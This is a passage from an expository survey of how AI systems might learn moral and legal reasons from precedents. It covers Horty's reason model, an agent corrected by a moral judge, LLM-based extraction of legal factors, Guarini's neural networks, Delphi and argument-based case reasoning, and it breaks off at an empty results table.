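The original reason model assumes that the stored decisions are consistent. But boards contradict each other, and so do parents. Canavotto considers the assumption unrealistic even in law. It also hinders researchers who treat a machine learning system's training data as precedents to explain its decisions, because training data is typically inconsistent. If the stored decisions were inconsistent, the original test would forbid every new decision, because adding a decision to an inconsistent collection leaves it inconsistent.

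Canavotto develops a solution that Horty had briefly suggested. A court must not introduce a *new* inconsistency, meaning a pair of opposing reasons that the collection ranks both ways after the decision but not before. For a consistent collection, this gives the same answers as the original test.

The lawyers' cases can show how it works, because they have the same structure as Canavotto's own abstract example. Suppose the board in the second case ignored the precedent and allowed the lawyer to stay silent because of the financial loss alone. The collection now ranks p1 above c1 and c1 above p1. A new case then arrives with all four factors: the right to know, goodwill, financial loss and distress. Checking each possible reason against the definition gives these results:

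| Side | Reasons the board may give | Reason it may not give |
|---|---|---|
| Tell | p2 alone; p1 and p2 together | p1 alone |
| Stay silent | c2 alone; c1 and c2 together | c1 alone |

The board can reach either verdict but can't base the verdict entirely on one of the two factors that the earlier decisions ranked in opposite ways. This is reasonable because it prevents the old disagreement from spreading to new combinations of reasons.

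Canavotto proves that at least one decision is always permissible, however inconsistent the collection of precedents, and that a court never has a duty to decide for both sides. She also explains how inconsistent precedents can produce consistent duties. For each side, the court considers a decision that relies on all of that side's factors in the new case, and checks whether a precedent already implies the whole ranking of factors that this decision would imply. If only one side has such a precedent, the court must decide for that side. If both sides or neither have one, it may decide for either.

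The rule is less attractive in the simplest case, where only the right to know and the financial loss are present. Before the second board's mistake, the lawyer had to tell. Now each side has a supporting precedent, so silence is also permissible. The mistake would have removed the duty even if fifty boards had ruled the other way, because the definition requires only one supporting precedent. A single wrong label in a collection of training examples could have the same effect.

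Legal systems have ways to prevent this. In England and Wales, for example, the Supreme Court binds the Court of Appeal, which binds the High Court, which binds the county courts. A precedent loses its force if a court with the power to overrule it has done so, or if the court that made it was unaware of a binding precedent (a decision *per incuriam*). Di Florio, Dong and Rotolo (2024), in *When Precedents Clash*, add the hierarchy of courts and the dates of decisions to the classifier version of the model, and work out the conditions under which these settle which of two conflicting precedents a court should follow.

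A family could adopt something similar by giving the parents' decisions priority over the babysitter's, and a hospital could rank its ethics committee above individual wards. But ethics in general has no equivalent of a supreme court, and a rule that later decisions replace earlier ones would be hard to defend, since moral views can get worse as well as better. Assigning authority to decision-makers is another moral choice, like choosing experts for an encoding project.

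### Agents that a judge corrects

Unlike a court, which decides before anyone acts on its ruling, a robot will sometimes act first and learn afterwards that it acted wrongly. *Acting for the Right Reasons*, by Kevin Baum, Lisa Dargasz and colleagues (2024), proposes a way for such an agent to learn reasons from corrections. The agent uses reinforcement learning, in which a program discovers by trial and error which actions earn rewards. An added component works out what the agent ought to do from the moral reasons it recognises, and a "shield" restricts it to actions consistent with those obligations. Within that limit, the agent pursues its ordinary task as well as it can.

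A human "moral judge" supplies the reasons by giving feedback on particular cases. The agent stores what it learns as a *reason theory*, which links facts to obligations and ranks the links. The theory draws on Horty's work, which treats reasons as default rules that hold unless something stronger defeats them.

A hypothetical hospital robot delivers medicines and has learned to stop when a patient asks for help. While carrying a drug for a cardiac arrest, it stops because a patient asks it to pick up their glasses. The judge says it should have kept going because the drug was urgent, so the robot adds urgency as a reason to continue and ranks it above a request for help. If the robot then meets a patient who has fallen and cannot speak, the correction doesn't cover the situation because nobody has asked for help, and the judge may have to step in again.

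As in the reason model, nobody has to write the complete theory in advance, and each correction comes with a reason, which makes it more informative than an ordinary reward. A low score for stopping might have taught the robot to ignore requests or avoid that corridor, whereas the judge identified the fact that should have changed its behaviour. The weakness is that the theory depends on what the judge believes. If she changes her mind about urgent deliveries, her decisions could conflict just as those of two disagreeing boards would.

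The 2024 paper sets out an architecture and a learning algorithm. Dargasz (2025), in *Integrating Reason-Based Moral Decision-Making in the Reinforcement Learning Architecture*, presents a first implementation and demonstrates it in initial experiments. These support the claim that the parts of the design, which combines logical rules with trial-and-error learning, can work together. They are not evidence that such an agent could cope with a real hospital, where recognising that a patient has fallen may be harder than ranking the reasons to stop.

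The support for the reason model is mostly mathematical. Canavotto's theorems guarantee that the constraints can always be met, and Liu and colleagues prove that a collection of precedents is consistent exactly when a classifier of a certain kind can represent it. Neither result depends on whether the factors are morally sensible. The robot childminder is a possible application, and comparing its conclusions with those of parents would test the model in a different way from a proof.

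### What people still have to supply

The model starts from a list of factors, each with a fixed direction, and from precedents with a stated reason, and any of these can change its answer. An omission in Truth-Teller made its comparison poorer, but here an omission can lead the program to report a duty that doesn't exist. If the person who encoded the second lawyer's case had overlooked the distress, only p1 and c1 would remain, and the program would report a duty to tell when the board in fact had a free choice.

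It can also be unclear whether a factor counts for or against an action. Distress usually favours silence, but it might favour telling the client if his alarm would lead him to find an experienced lawyer in time. *Normative Reasoning for AI* (Ciabattoni, Horty and colleagues, 2023) reports on a week-long seminar where a working group sketched a more flexible scheme, in which the same feature can count for an action, against it or not at all, depending on the person and the issue. This is closer to how people often talk about reasons, but the person encoding them has to specify more. The group also noted that its scheme could not yet represent considerations that merely strengthen or weaken a reason, and that it could represent only choices between two options.

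The reason model also has the second limitation, since every outcome is a decision for one of two sides. Victor's third option, asking an experienced colleague to supervise the work, cannot be an outcome. An encoder could add "a colleague is available" as a factor, but the program would still have to classify the case as telling or staying silent. One could compare the options in pairs, but that would require obtaining more decisions and deciding what to do if the results form a circle.

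Courts usually state the reason for a decision, and ethics boards often do, but a parent who says "not today" does not. When no reason is stated, the program could treat all the factors that favored the winning side as the reason, as the result model does, but it would then learn less from each decision.

Canavotto and Horty's approach reduces this burden by dividing it among the people who make the decisions. Each can describe one situation they know well, and nobody has to anticipate every conflict. The mother needs to record only that her daughter missed lunch and that dinner was an hour away, which is much easier than writing general rules about snacks. Responsibility is also fairly clear, because a user can trace each ranking to a decision and ask the person who made it. Nobody has to write the ranking, but people still have to express each decision in factors, and their factors have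 to match. If the father records "hungry" where the mother recorded "missed lunch", the robot cannot match the two as the same consideration.

The AXAIS project in Vienna is trying to automate more of the work. It runs from December 2024 to November 2028, according to the Vienna Science and Technology Fund's page *Acquiring and explaining norms for AI systems*. Its leaders are the logician Agata Ciabattoni, Horty, and the AI researcher Cristinel Mateis. They say that acquiring normative information and representing it in a form machines can use is a central open problem. They plan to combine language processing, logic and legal reasoning in a framework that automatically translates large collections of norms, such as traffic codes, into a form that AI systems can apply and explain. The framework should also make it possible to derive complex normative information from simple decisions, as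 in case-based legal reasoning.

Traffic codes show why the project might need both parts. In the seminar report, Louise Dennis describes her group's work formalising the UK Highway Code, which includes rules such as "be considerate to other road users". A program can translate that sentence into logic, but a car could not use the translation to decide whether to let a cyclist pull out on a wet night with a bus close behind. Decisions about particular manoeuvres could gradually give "considerate" a more definite meaning, as the engineers' board's decisions did for provision II.1.a. A person, or a program that reads text, would still have to recognise the cyclist, the rain and the bus as the factors that mattered.

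## The view that reasons should be extracted from the text of past decisions

Judges and ethics boards usually explain their decisions in writing. A judge who thinks that a driver's nervousness justified detaining him will normally say so, and a board that relies on a client's right to know will cite it. Supporters of extraction want a program to read these explanations and pick out the reasons, so that nobody has to convert each decision into factors by hand. The reasons would then come from the people who had the authority to decide. A program could also link each reason to the sentence that states it, so that users could check it. Supporters want to make written decisions as usable as the chemical data that META-DENDRAL learned from.

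This involves two tasks. In *coding*, a program receives a list of factors with their definitions and determines which are present in a new text. In *discovery*, it receives only the texts and must produce the list itself. If the list contains "the lawyer lacks relevant experience", coding Victor's story means recognising that this factor is present because he has never handled that kind of transaction. Discovery would mean reading fifty rulings about lawyers and noticing that inexperience repeatedly affects the outcome, before anyone has named it as a factor. A program that codes well replaces the encoder, while one that discovers factors also takes over some of the work of the experts who design the list.

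### Finding known factors in a new text

Coding has the longer history. Kevin Ashley's program HYPO compared disputes about trade secrets along dimensions, such as how many outsiders a company had told about its secret. The company's position was strongest if it had told nobody and weakened as it told more people. CATO, a later program that taught law students to argue from cases, used 26 factors derived from these dimensions. For example, a signed non-disclosure agreement favours the company, and the defendant benefits if anyone could learn the secret by taking the product apart.

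People did the coding for both programs. According to *Using LLMs to Discover Legal Factors* (Gray, Savelka and colleagues, 2024), researchers doing such work traditionally read each opinion for sentences showing that a factor's facts had occurred, and for signs that the court had decided as it did because of the factor or despite it. Finding those signs requires more than finding the right words, since a court may mention a signed agreement in its history of the dispute and never rely on it.

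Brüninghaus and Ashley, in *Toward Adding Knowledge to Learning Algorithms for Indexing Legal Cases*, wrote that the cost of representing cases by hand was slowing the development and wider use of case-based legal programs. Their program SMILE used a learning algorithm to classify texts by whether they contained each factor. A classifier learns little from a sentence such as "Harlow showed Brandt the formula", because the next dispute will involve other people and another product. Replacing the names with roles gives "The plaintiff showed the defendant the information", which could occur in any such dispute. SMILE coded cases better when it made these replacements and analysed the language of the text.

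Brüninghaus and Ashley also built IBP, which predicts who will win a case from its factors. It combines a model of the issues in trade-secret law with comparisons between cases, and it explains its predictions. IBP was more accurate than every method they compared it with, including several common machine-learning algorithms and predictions based on HYPO's and CATO's standards of relevance. Both the legal model and the case comparisons contributed to its accuracy.

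When SMILE supplied the factors, the combined system could start from a text and still predict the outcome with some success. But SMILE's results were much weaker than IBP's, so the main difficulty was recognising the factors. The texts were also summaries by law students, who had already decided which facts to keep. Later researchers applied automatic coding to full court opinions, divorce cases and disputes over internet domain names, but they still needed someone to supply the list of factors.

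### From fifty opinions to a list of factors

Gray and his colleagues tried to produce the list of factors itself with large language models. They chose a narrow legal question. In the United States, police may detain a motorist if they have a reasonable suspicion of drug trafficking, and courts later decide whether the facts the officer observed were enough. The researchers already had an expert list of factors from earlier work to compare the new lists with. They used 174 opinions, randomly selected from a collection of 300.

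The method has four steps:

1. A version of GPT-4 finds the paragraphs that contain the court's analysis and conclusion. In 103 cases, Gray and colleagues compared its choice with an attorney's. On average, the model's paragraphs contained 97 per cent of the factors in the attorney's.
2. A model reads 50 of the opinions and proposes factors. The prompt explains what a legal factor is, gives an example from trade-secret law and asks for factors that directly support the court's conclusion. It includes no knowledge about drug stops beyond the legal question.
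3. A person or a model merges and rewrites these rough factors.
4. A model codes the opinions with the finished list, and a statistical program uses the factors to predict whether the court found reasonable suspicion.

In the second step, the model processed the opinions ten at a time, because models can miss information in the middle of a long input and because a person can check ten opinions more easily than fifty.

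Choices in the third step look like editing but affect the law the program learns. The rough factors overlapped. One covered physical signs of stress, such as shaking and sweating, and another combined unusual nervousness with implausible or changing explanations. A refined factor like the paper's example combines nervous behaviour with evasive answers. A frightened driver who tells the truth and a calm one who lies could then get the same factor, and in the reason model, a precedent about one could bind a court considering the other.

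The human editor knew neither this area of law nor the expert list. He read three drug cases and the same guidelines the models received, which were to merge near-duplicate factors, keep distinct ones separate, and not discard a factor merely because it appeared only once.

### How well the factors predicted the decisions

The courts found reasonable suspicion in 71 per cent of the cases, so a program that always predicted suspicion would be right 71 per cent of the time without having learned anything. Gray and colleagues therefore used the Matthews correlation coefficient (MCC), which takes both kinds of mistake into account:

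$$\text{MCC} = \frac{TP \cdot TN - FP \cdot FN}{\sqrt{(TP+FP)(TP+FN)(TN+FP)(TN+FN)}}$$

*TP* is the number of cases in which the program correctly predicts suspicion, and *TN* is the number in which it correctly predicts none. *FP* is the number in which it predicts suspicion but the court found none, and *FN* is the number in which it predicts none but the court found suspicion. A score of 1 means that every prediction is right, 0 means that the predictions are no better than chance, and −1 means that every prediction is wrong. The program that always predicts suspicion scores 0.

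Gray and colleagues trained their prediction programs on 80 per cent of the cases and tested them on the rest, which would be about 35 opinions. Suppose the court found suspicion in 25 of these, and a program classifies 22 of the 25 correctly, along with 6 of the other 10. Its accuracy is 80 per cent, but its MCC is (22 × 6 − 4 × 3) / √(26 × 25 × 10 × 9), or about 0.50.

They used two standard prediction methods. An elastic net gives each factor a weight and keeps the weights small, and a random forest combines the predictions of many decision trees.

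| List of factors | Who coded the opinions | Elastic net | Random forest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Written by experts | Expert | 0.56 | 0.66 |
| Written by experts | Llama | 0.52 | 0.61 |
| Written by experts | GPT-4o | 0.32 | 0.41 |
| Proposed by a model, refined by a person | Llama | 0.56 | 0.46 |
| Proposed by a model, refined by a person | GPT-4o | 0.30 | 0.31 |
| Proposed and refined by models | Llama | 0.24 | Close to 0 |
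| Proposed and refined by models | GPT-4o | 0.36 | 0.20 |

The first three rows concern coding. With the experts' list, Llama's coding predicted decisions almost as well as the expert's, a large improvement on the weak coding that had limited SMILE. GPT-4o did much worse with the same list, so the result depends heavily on the model.

The other rows concern discovery. With Llama as the coder, the list a person had refined did as well as the expert's coding on one method and clearly worse on the other. This is impressive because that person had read only three drug cases, while legal scholars may have to read hundreds to compile such a list. The fully automatic lists did worst overall, and Gray and colleagues conclude that a process with no human involvement still needs improvement.

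However, the advantage of human refinement comes almost entirely from the Llama rows. With GPT-4o, the automatic list scored a little higher than the human one on the elastic net and somewhat lower on the random forest. The test set is also small. In the example above, correctly classifying one more of the ten cases without suspicion would raise the MCC from 0.50 to 0.58, so some of the smaller differences in the table may come from one or two opinions. Gray and colleagues do not say whether they kept the 50 opinions used for discovery out of the test set. If they did not, the new lists had a slight advantage.

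### Factors that were not reasons

All the refined lists, including the person's, contained the officer's training and experience. Opinions about drug stops mention this constantly, but it is not a factor. It may make a judge more likely to believe the officer's account, but it cannot count against the driver. The lists also included other things that cannot support the initial suspicion, such as how long the stop lasted, which is a separate legal issue, and whether a dog had detected drugs, since officers bring in the dog only after deciding they have reasonable suspicion.

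A program that extracts reasons from ethics opinions could easily make the same mistake. If a board describes every engineer as licensed, a program that looks for recurring facts will pick out the licence as important, even if the board has never treated it as a reason. The human editor's mistakes suggest that part of the problem is missing knowledge of the field, which a better prompt or an expert editor could supply.

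Llama's own list also mixed very broad factors with very narrow ones. "Unusual Behavior" covers almost anything a driver might do, while "Excessive or Unusual Attention to Luggage or Packages" is oddly specific. When Gray and colleagues compared the meanings of the definitions, six of Llama's factors had no counterpart among the experts' factors, and eight of the experts' factors had none in Llama's list. In a system based on precedent, the uneven level of detail would distort how many later cases each decision governs. A decision based on "unusual behavior" could bind courts in cases that have little in common, and one based on attention to luggage would seldom apply.

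In the experiment, Llama also listed a plausible new factor, "use of disguise or deception", with the example of packages wrapped in Christmas paper to make a smuggler look like an innocent traveller. Gray and colleagues traced this to a passage, previously unknown to them, in a Pennsylvania case. They consider it a possible new factor, or at least a useful subdivision of their existing factor for suspicious luggage, depending on whether other judges have used it. The passage reports what a trooper said about smugglers, so one would also have to check that the judges relied on it. Even so, Llama did more than GenEth, which could show that a feature was missing but left the ethicist to name it.

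### Looking for factors inside a model

A model that assigns the right factor to a text may have recognised the fact pattern or reacted to familiar wording. In *Where Do Legal Factors Live in LLMs?*, Zhang and Ashley (2026) looked for the 26 CATO factors in the activations of three fairly small models. Activations are the numbers a model computes as it processes a text.

Real cases usually contain several factors, so the researchers had another language model write short passages that each expressed a particular factor. A second model checked the labels, and a third settled disagreements. This produced 6,992 passages with a factor and 901 without any. Human judgments matched the models' labels on 217 of the 220 passages checked.

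Zhang and Ashley trained a *linear probe* for each factor, a simple classifier that predicts from the activations whether the factor is present. They measured each probe by its area under the curve (AUC), the probability that it scores a random passage with the factor higher than a random passage without it. An AUC of 0.5 is chance, and 1 is perfect. At the best of the three layers they tested in each model, every factor had an AUC of at least 0.998.

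A classifier that only counted words and pairs of adjacent words was also nearly perfect. The activations clearly contain information about the factors, but these passages cannot show whether that information goes beyond the wording. A harder test would use passages with almost the same words but different facts. "The client knew the risk but the lawyer did not" and "the lawyer knew the risk but the client did not" contain the same words, but only the second suggests that the lawyer may have kept something from the client. Zhang and Ashley propose similar tests, such as passages in which someone other than the company takes the security measures.

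They also used sparse autoencoders, which re-express the activations as many features, only a few of which are active at a time. At the middle layer, one well-chosen feature gave an average AUC of about 0.95 and five gave about 0.99, compared with 0.53 to 0.58 for five random features. A person could therefore inspect a few features instead of thousands of numbers.

But in the smallest model, one of these features was the best single indicator both that someone *could* have discovered the secret by taking the product apart and that the defendant actually *had*. These are legally different, since the first concerns how secret the information was and the second what the defendant did. AUC can be high despite this sort of confusion, because passages that express the first factor make up roughly 3 or 4 per cent of the negative examples for the second. A classifier that could not tell the two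 apart, but made no other mistakes, would still have an AUC of about 0.98. The probes on the full activations did better than that, so they must have separated most of these passages too, though perhaps only by their wording.

Zhang and Ashley did not test whether the models use these features when they write an answer. They suggest suppressing or strengthening a feature to see whether the output changes. If that worked on real opinions, an auditor might be able to find out why a program had missed a factor, which the extracted list alone does not show.

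### Comparing cases after the coding

A program that has extracted the factors still has to compare the cases. In *Thinking Longer, Not Always Smarter*, Zhang, Grabmair and colleagues (2026) tested whether language models could do this. They gave the models two trade-secret cases, each already coded with four factors, so the test did not involve reading prose. For the harder tasks, they also gave the models a diagram linking the factors to broader legal concerns.

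Suppose a company won the precedent partly because it had guarded its secret, and the company in the current case took no such measures. This is a *distinction*, a difference that makes the precedent a weaker argument for the current company. Suppose the current company did make outsiders promise confidentiality. If guarding a secret and obtaining such promises both support the broader claim that a company protected its secret, the company can *downplay* the distinction by pointing to the promises. If the company had nothing else to support that claim, the defendant could *emphasise* the distinction. A factor may bear on several concerns, so sometimes one side can emphasise a distinction and the other can downplay it. A distinction is *significant* if one side can emphasise it and the other cannot downplay it.

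| Task | Five models that reason before answering | One model without this reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Find all the distinctions | 100% | 100% |
| Decide whether the parties can emphasise or downplay a given distinction | 65–92% | 30% |
| Find all the significant distinctions | 11–34% | 0% |

Each task had 253 problems. In the last task, an answer counted as correct only if it contained exactly the right set of distinctions, so a model that found two of three significant distinctions scored the same as one that found none. The models date from 2025, and newer ones may well do better.

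Zhang and colleagues also found that the models wrote more reasoning before wrong answers than before right ones. On the second task, GPT-5 used 45 per cent more text when it was wrong. They take this as a sign of unfocused thinking, but the harder problems may have needed more steps and also produced more mistakes.

A conventional program produced the correct answers by applying the definitions to the coded factors. This suggests it would be sensible to have a language model read the opinion and a conventional program compare the factors. Such a system would still need coded factors, even if a machine did all the coding. It would also use the same definition of significance, and Zhang and colleagues tested whether models could follow that definition, not whether lawyers would agree with it.

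### Expert opinions on research ethics

Researchers have tried to use programs to extract several kinds of information from written ethics decisions. A program that extracts a reason has to identify the relevant fact, the action that fact favours and some sign that the decision-maker relied on it. A topic such as "confidentiality" provides much less information. So does a citation of the confidentiality rule, since the board may have applied the rule, rejected it or mentioned it in passing.

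In *Are LLMs Complicated Ethical Dilemma Analyzers?*, Du, Liu and colleagues (2025) compared four language models' analyses of 51 dilemmas in scientific research with expert opinions on the same dilemmas, which involved issues such as authorship, animal experiments and informed consent. Each model had to write a five-part analysis, with one part on the key factors to consider. Language models also rearranged the expert opinions into the same five parts.

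For the key factors, the models scored between 0.44 and 0.48 on what Du and colleagues describe as accuracy, but the scale measures how similar two texts are. A little over half of the score comes from an automatic estimate of how close the texts are in meaning, and the rest from shared words, shared phrases and the number of edits needed to turn one into the other. This is a poor way to check reasons. "The technician should be an author because she designed the test" and "the technician should not be an author merely because she ran the test" share most of their words but support opposite actions. Conversely, two experts who gave the same reason in different words could get a low score.

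Four non-experts also answered the questions. They did much worse than the models on the measures of shared wording, but about as well on similarity of meaning, so some of the models' advantage may have come from writing in a style closer to the experts'. The study gives some evidence that models raise the same topics as experts, but it does not establish how many of the experts' reasons the models found. Measuring that would require listing the reasons in each expert opinion and checking the model's analysis for each one.

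### Disciplinary decisions about engineers in Quebec

*Canary in the Mine* (Mackenzie, Kesavan and colleagues, 2025) studied 387 disciplinary decisions about engineers in Quebec from 2010 to 2024. Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash summarised each decision, including the charges and the circumstances, and then extracted the charges on which the engineer was found guilty. A simple text search collected the numbers of the articles violated in the code of ethics.

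The researchers checked 77 decisions by hand. The program had found every violated article, and about 92 per cent of the articles it listed were correct. Most of the incorrect ones came from suspended proceedings or from charges that the decision repeated at the sentencing stage. This is accurate enough for the study, which aimed to find common kinds of misconduct that engineering courses should cover. Across the decisions, the program counted 668 violations, including 93 of an article about honesty and respect towards clients.

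These are cited rules, but using a decision as a precedent would also require knowing what the engineer did and what counted in his favour. The same article could apply to an engineer who misled a client to hide his own mistake and to one who did so to protect an injured colleague's privacy. The summaries Mackenzie and colleagues produced describe the circumstances, which would include some of these facts, but their count uses only the article numbers. Extracting the facts would be a natural next step, though harder to check because reasons, unlike articles, have no official numbers.

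### Principles and conflicts in ProEthica

ProEthica, the tool that drafts structured descriptions of engineering ethics opinions, comes closest to extracting reasons, because it identifies connections that a list of topics would leave out. It extracted principles and obligations from Case 24-2, about an engineer's use of artificial intelligence, and then looked for conflicts between them. Rauch and Weber report that it found two tensions between principles, and their example is efficiency against competence. It also found two conflicts between obligations, such as delivering the work on time and validating it first, and linked the engineer's lack of competence to the violation of an obligation.

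Identifying a conflict between two considerations still does not establish which had priority. A program might be able to infer this from the board's conclusion, because the text of a decided case includes the board's analysis. But it would first have to identify which considerations the board relied on, which is difficult when the extracted lists are long. The draft for this one case contained 18 principles and 18 obligations, while CATO used 26 factors for a whole area of law.

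The length matters because, in the reason model, a longer stated reason settles fewer cases. If a program recorded all 18 principles as the board's reason, the precedent would rank only reasons that contained all 18, so it would constrain hardly any later case. Someone would have to reduce the list to the two or three considerations the decision depended on, which may be a good use of a reviewer's time.

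A user can describe a new dilemma in ordinary prose, which is easier than writing in SIROCCO's restricted language. But the result still depends on her choice of words, such as whether she writes "postponed" or "refused" in the flood case. Private moral decisions are a greater difficulty because most people never write them down.

We also do not know how accurate ProEthica's extracted reasons are. Rauch and Weber tested whether its descriptions helped to find the precedents that the board had cited, but a program could do this partly by matching topics. In *Precedent-Based Professional Role Ethics for AI Decision Analysis*, Rauch (2025) reported that in early tests the system followed professional standards better than a language model alone, but gave no figures. He also planned a comparison with descriptions annotated by experts. If the experts marked the reasons the board had relied on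 without seeing the program's draft, the comparison would measure how many of those reasons the program had found and how many others it had added.

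## The view that coded reasons are unnecessary

ProEthica's draft for a single engineering case contained 133 entries, and someone still had to work out which of them the board had relied on. A more radical approach is to drop the entries and have a program learn from stories paired with verdicts, or read earlier decisions in their original prose. Nobody would then have to name, grade or rank a reason.

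The best argument for this view is that transcription loses information. In the flood case, the encoder had to record either a refusal or a postponement, although Client B's instruction was a little of both. A program that reads the instruction itself does not have to choose. A fixed vocabulary can also be incomplete. Fungwacharakorn, Zin and colleagues (2025) point out in *Argumentative Reasoning with Language Models on Non-factorized Case Bases* that nobody can list every factor in advance, because new cases can bring new ones. If CATO's 26 factors do not cover the fact that decides a dispute, even a careful encoder cannot record it.

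People also seem to manage without such lists. The philosopher Marcello Guarini observes that children recognise and use similarities between situations, although nobody tells them in great detail which situations are alike. *Rules*, a philosophical essay, similarly credits other animals with moral perception and moral norms, although they have no language in which to state a rule. *Artificial Moral Cognition* concludes that moral agents should learn patterns from data instead of following rules. Guarini's models put this idea into practice, although the paper notes that few models do.

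### Guarini's networks

An artificial neural network consists of simple units joined by weighted connections. Training adjusts the weights until the network's outputs match the desired ones. In papers from 2005 and 2006, Guarini used small networks to explore whether a program could classify moral cases without stated moral principles.

Wallach (2007), in *Artificial Moral Agents (AMAs)*, describes Guarini's early experiment, which trained a network on 22 short cases. Jack killing Jill counted as permissible in a case where innocent lives were saved, but not in one where he made a lot of money. The network then did relatively well at classifying 38 further cases. However, it could acquire a bias for or against one sex if the training set lacked matching cases for Jack and Jill.

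A later version used more cases, 59 for training and 267 for testing. Each case combines an agent and a victim (Jack and Jill, in either order), one of two actions (killing or allowing to die), and phrases drawn from six motives and eight consequences. The network receives one phrase at a time, and 24 of its units store a record of what it has processed so far. The correct output is 1 for a permissible action and −1 for an impermissible one.

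Guarini trained this network in two ways. In "straight" training, the network classifies the case only after the last phrase. In "subcase" training, it also classifies the case while the phrases are still arriving. Some networks that could not learn by straight training learned by subcase training, and where both methods worked, subcase training was always faster.

This result is awkward for anyone who thinks that verdicts are enough to train the network. If the desired verdict changes from impermissible to permissible when the network receives the phrase about saving innocent lives, the trainer has shown it which phrase made the difference, which comes close to giving it a reason.

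The inputs weaken the case further, because someone had already picked out the morally relevant motive or consequence and put it in a standard form, such as "out of revenge" or "freedom from an imposed burden results." An encoder for Truth-Teller does much the same. Guarini did not specify the direction and strength of each consideration, and the network learned these from the verdicts. The experiments therefore suggest that people may not need to rank reasons by hand, at least in a very small domain, but they don't show that a program can manage without someone selecting the relevant facts.

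### What changing a verdict seems to require

Guarini (2006), in *Particularism and the Classification and Reclassification of Moral Cases*, concluded that a network might classify non-trivial cases without principles, but that reclassifying them was more problematic. Reclassification means changing one's verdict on a case after comparing it with others. Guarini argued that principles seem important for this because people need them to pick out the morally relevant differences between similar cases.

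Guarini's later work discusses a thought experiment that shows what reclassifying a case involves. Judith Jarvis Thomson imagined that someone kidnaps you and connects you to a famous violinist, who will die unless he can use your kidneys for months. Many people think you may disconnect yourself. Thomson compared this with a pregnancy resulting from rape, since force has made one life dependent on another in both cases. The comparison has changed some people's minds about abortion in such cases, while others reply that disconnecting the violinist only lets him die, whereas abortion kills. Guarini takes no side, but both groups have to say which feature matters, and the network cannot do this. An engineer could relabel the case and retrain the network, but then the engineer would have reclassified it.

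The activations of the later network's internal units might help. Guarini trained the network to treat letting someone die to escape an imposed burden as permissible, and killing for the same purpose as impermissible. He then examined these activations using a distance measure that accounts for the shape of a cluster of cases as well as its centre. By this measure, one killing case was closer to the permissible cases than to the impermissible ones, although the network's final output for it was "impermissible".

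Guarini also tested the two features separately. When he described a killing with no motive or consequence, the output was "impermissible". When he replaced the action with a meaningless blank and kept the freedom from a burden, the output was "permissible". His explanation is that each feature pushes in a constant direction throughout the network, but that freedom from the burden carries more weight than killing in the internal units and less at the output. This is plausible, though he accepts that another measure of distance might group the cases differently.

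The network may therefore contain implicit reasons, including one that conflicts with its own verdict. But it cannot represent or offer those reasons on its own, according to *Case Classification, Similarities, Spaces of Reasons, and Coherences* (Guarini, 2013). A separate process would have to extract them and use them to compare cases, and that process could make mistakes. So even Guarini, who built these networks, expects that a system would need to make some of its reasons explicit to revise its moral views.

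### Delphi and its 1.7 million judgements

Guarini's networks could process only a few stock phrases. Delphi, which the Allen Institute for AI released in October 2021, accepted almost any short description of an everyday situation. *Can Machines Learn Morality?* (2021) describes its training data, the Commonsense Norm Bank, as 1.7 million judgements by crowdworkers, drawn from existing collections. Encoding these by hand would have taken about 1,900 working years at the two hours each assumed earlier for engineering opinions. Most of the entries are far shorter than an opinion, but hand encoding still could not come near this coverage.

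Delphi's accuracy was also high on its own test data. *Does Moral Code Have a Moral Code?* (2022) reports 80.4 per cent when the possible answers were good, discretionary and bad, and 94.5 per cent when good and discretionary counted as one answer. Most of the errors were therefore confusions between good and discretionary, which are fairly mild. But the test cases came from the same sources as the training cases, so the figures do not show how accurate Delphi would be on unfamiliar questions from the public.

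Carnegie Council's *Money Can't Buy You Morality* lists some of Delphi's answers about spending on Christmas presents for one's own children. Spending $15 was reasonable, $15,000 and $15 million were both okay, and $15 billion was wasteful. Visitors also found it relatively easy to get racist, sexist and pro-genocidal answers, and its builders added a disclaimer to the website within days. Unlike Truth-Teller, Delphi had no label that someone could correct, so its builders could only train it on more examples and hope that the answer about $15 million changed without making other answers worse.

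Later work has mainly studied Delphi and built on it. ClarifyDelphi (2023) deals with recognising when a moral question needs more information before anyone answers it. *Investigating machine moral judgement through the Delphi experiment* (Jiang, Hwang and colleagues, 2025) presented the project in *Nature Machine Intelligence*, when millions of people were already using chatbots to help them make decisions.

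### Precedents that nobody has coded

A program could also keep past decisions as prose and consult them when a new case arrives. Unlike a trained network, it could then show which precedent it had used. In December 2025, Fungwacharakorn and colleagues tested such a system, AAM-CBR, on invented credit card applications. These are similar in structure to moral cases, with considerations for and against and a decision either way.

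AAM-CBR builds on an older method, AA-CBR, which treats cases as arguments that can attack each other. Each past case is a set of factors with an outcome. One past case attacks another if three conditions hold:

- their outcomes differ;
- the attacking case has all the factors of the other case and at least one more;
- no case with the attacker's outcome lies between them, with more factors than the attacked case and fewer than the attacker.

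A more detailed decision thus works as an exception to a less detailed one. The method also needs a default outcome, which it treats as a case with no factors. The new case attacks every precedent that has a factor the new case lacks, which removes that precedent as irrelevant. The program accepts all arguments that nothing attacks, then those that the accepted arguments defend, and so on. It returns the default outcome if the default case is among the accepted arguments, and the opposite outcome otherwise.

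Suppose a bank rejected an applicant with a limited credit history. It approved another who also had a limited credit history, as well as insufficient income, but who had a long, stable employment history. A new applicant has a limited credit history and a good relationship with the bank. The approval is irrelevant because the new applicant has neither insufficient income nor a long employment history. Only the rejection remains, so the answer is to reject, whichever outcome is the default.

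AA-CBR ignores which side a factor favours. Suppose the only precedent is a bank's approval of someone with low debts, late payments and a limited credit history, and the bank's stated reason was low debt. If a new applicant has the same low debts and late payments but a longer credit history, the reason model would require approval. AA-CBR instead discards the precedent, because the new applicant lacks the limited credit history, and falls back on the default. If the default is rejection, the new applicant is rejected despite having a stronger case.

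In AAM-CBR, language models do the coding that people would otherwise do in advance:

1. Someone supplies the new case as a list of factors.
2. A language model attached to each precedent reads its prose and judges whether the new case's factors cover the situation it describes. If they do not, the precedent plays no further part.
3. For each remaining precedent, the model picks out which of the new case's factors are present in it.
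4. A conventional program applies the rules of attack and works out the answer.

No one has to code the old cases beforehand, so they don't need recoding when a new factor turns up. They can also stay private, since each model receives only its own precedent and the list of factors for the new case. But the method still uses factors, because a person has to write that list and the language models produce temporary codings of the old cases.

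The baseline is therefore the purest test of doing without coded precedents. The model receives all the precedents and the new case in one prompt and has to give the outcome. Fungwacharakorn and colleagues tried this with and without instructions to argue step by step in the manner of AA-CBR. They used ten possible factors and 50 test sets, each with ten precedents and five new cases. The table gives the results for GPT-4o, first with rejection as the default and then with approval.

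| Factors in the new case | One prompt, no instructions | One prompt, with instructions | AAM-CBR |
|---|---|---|---|
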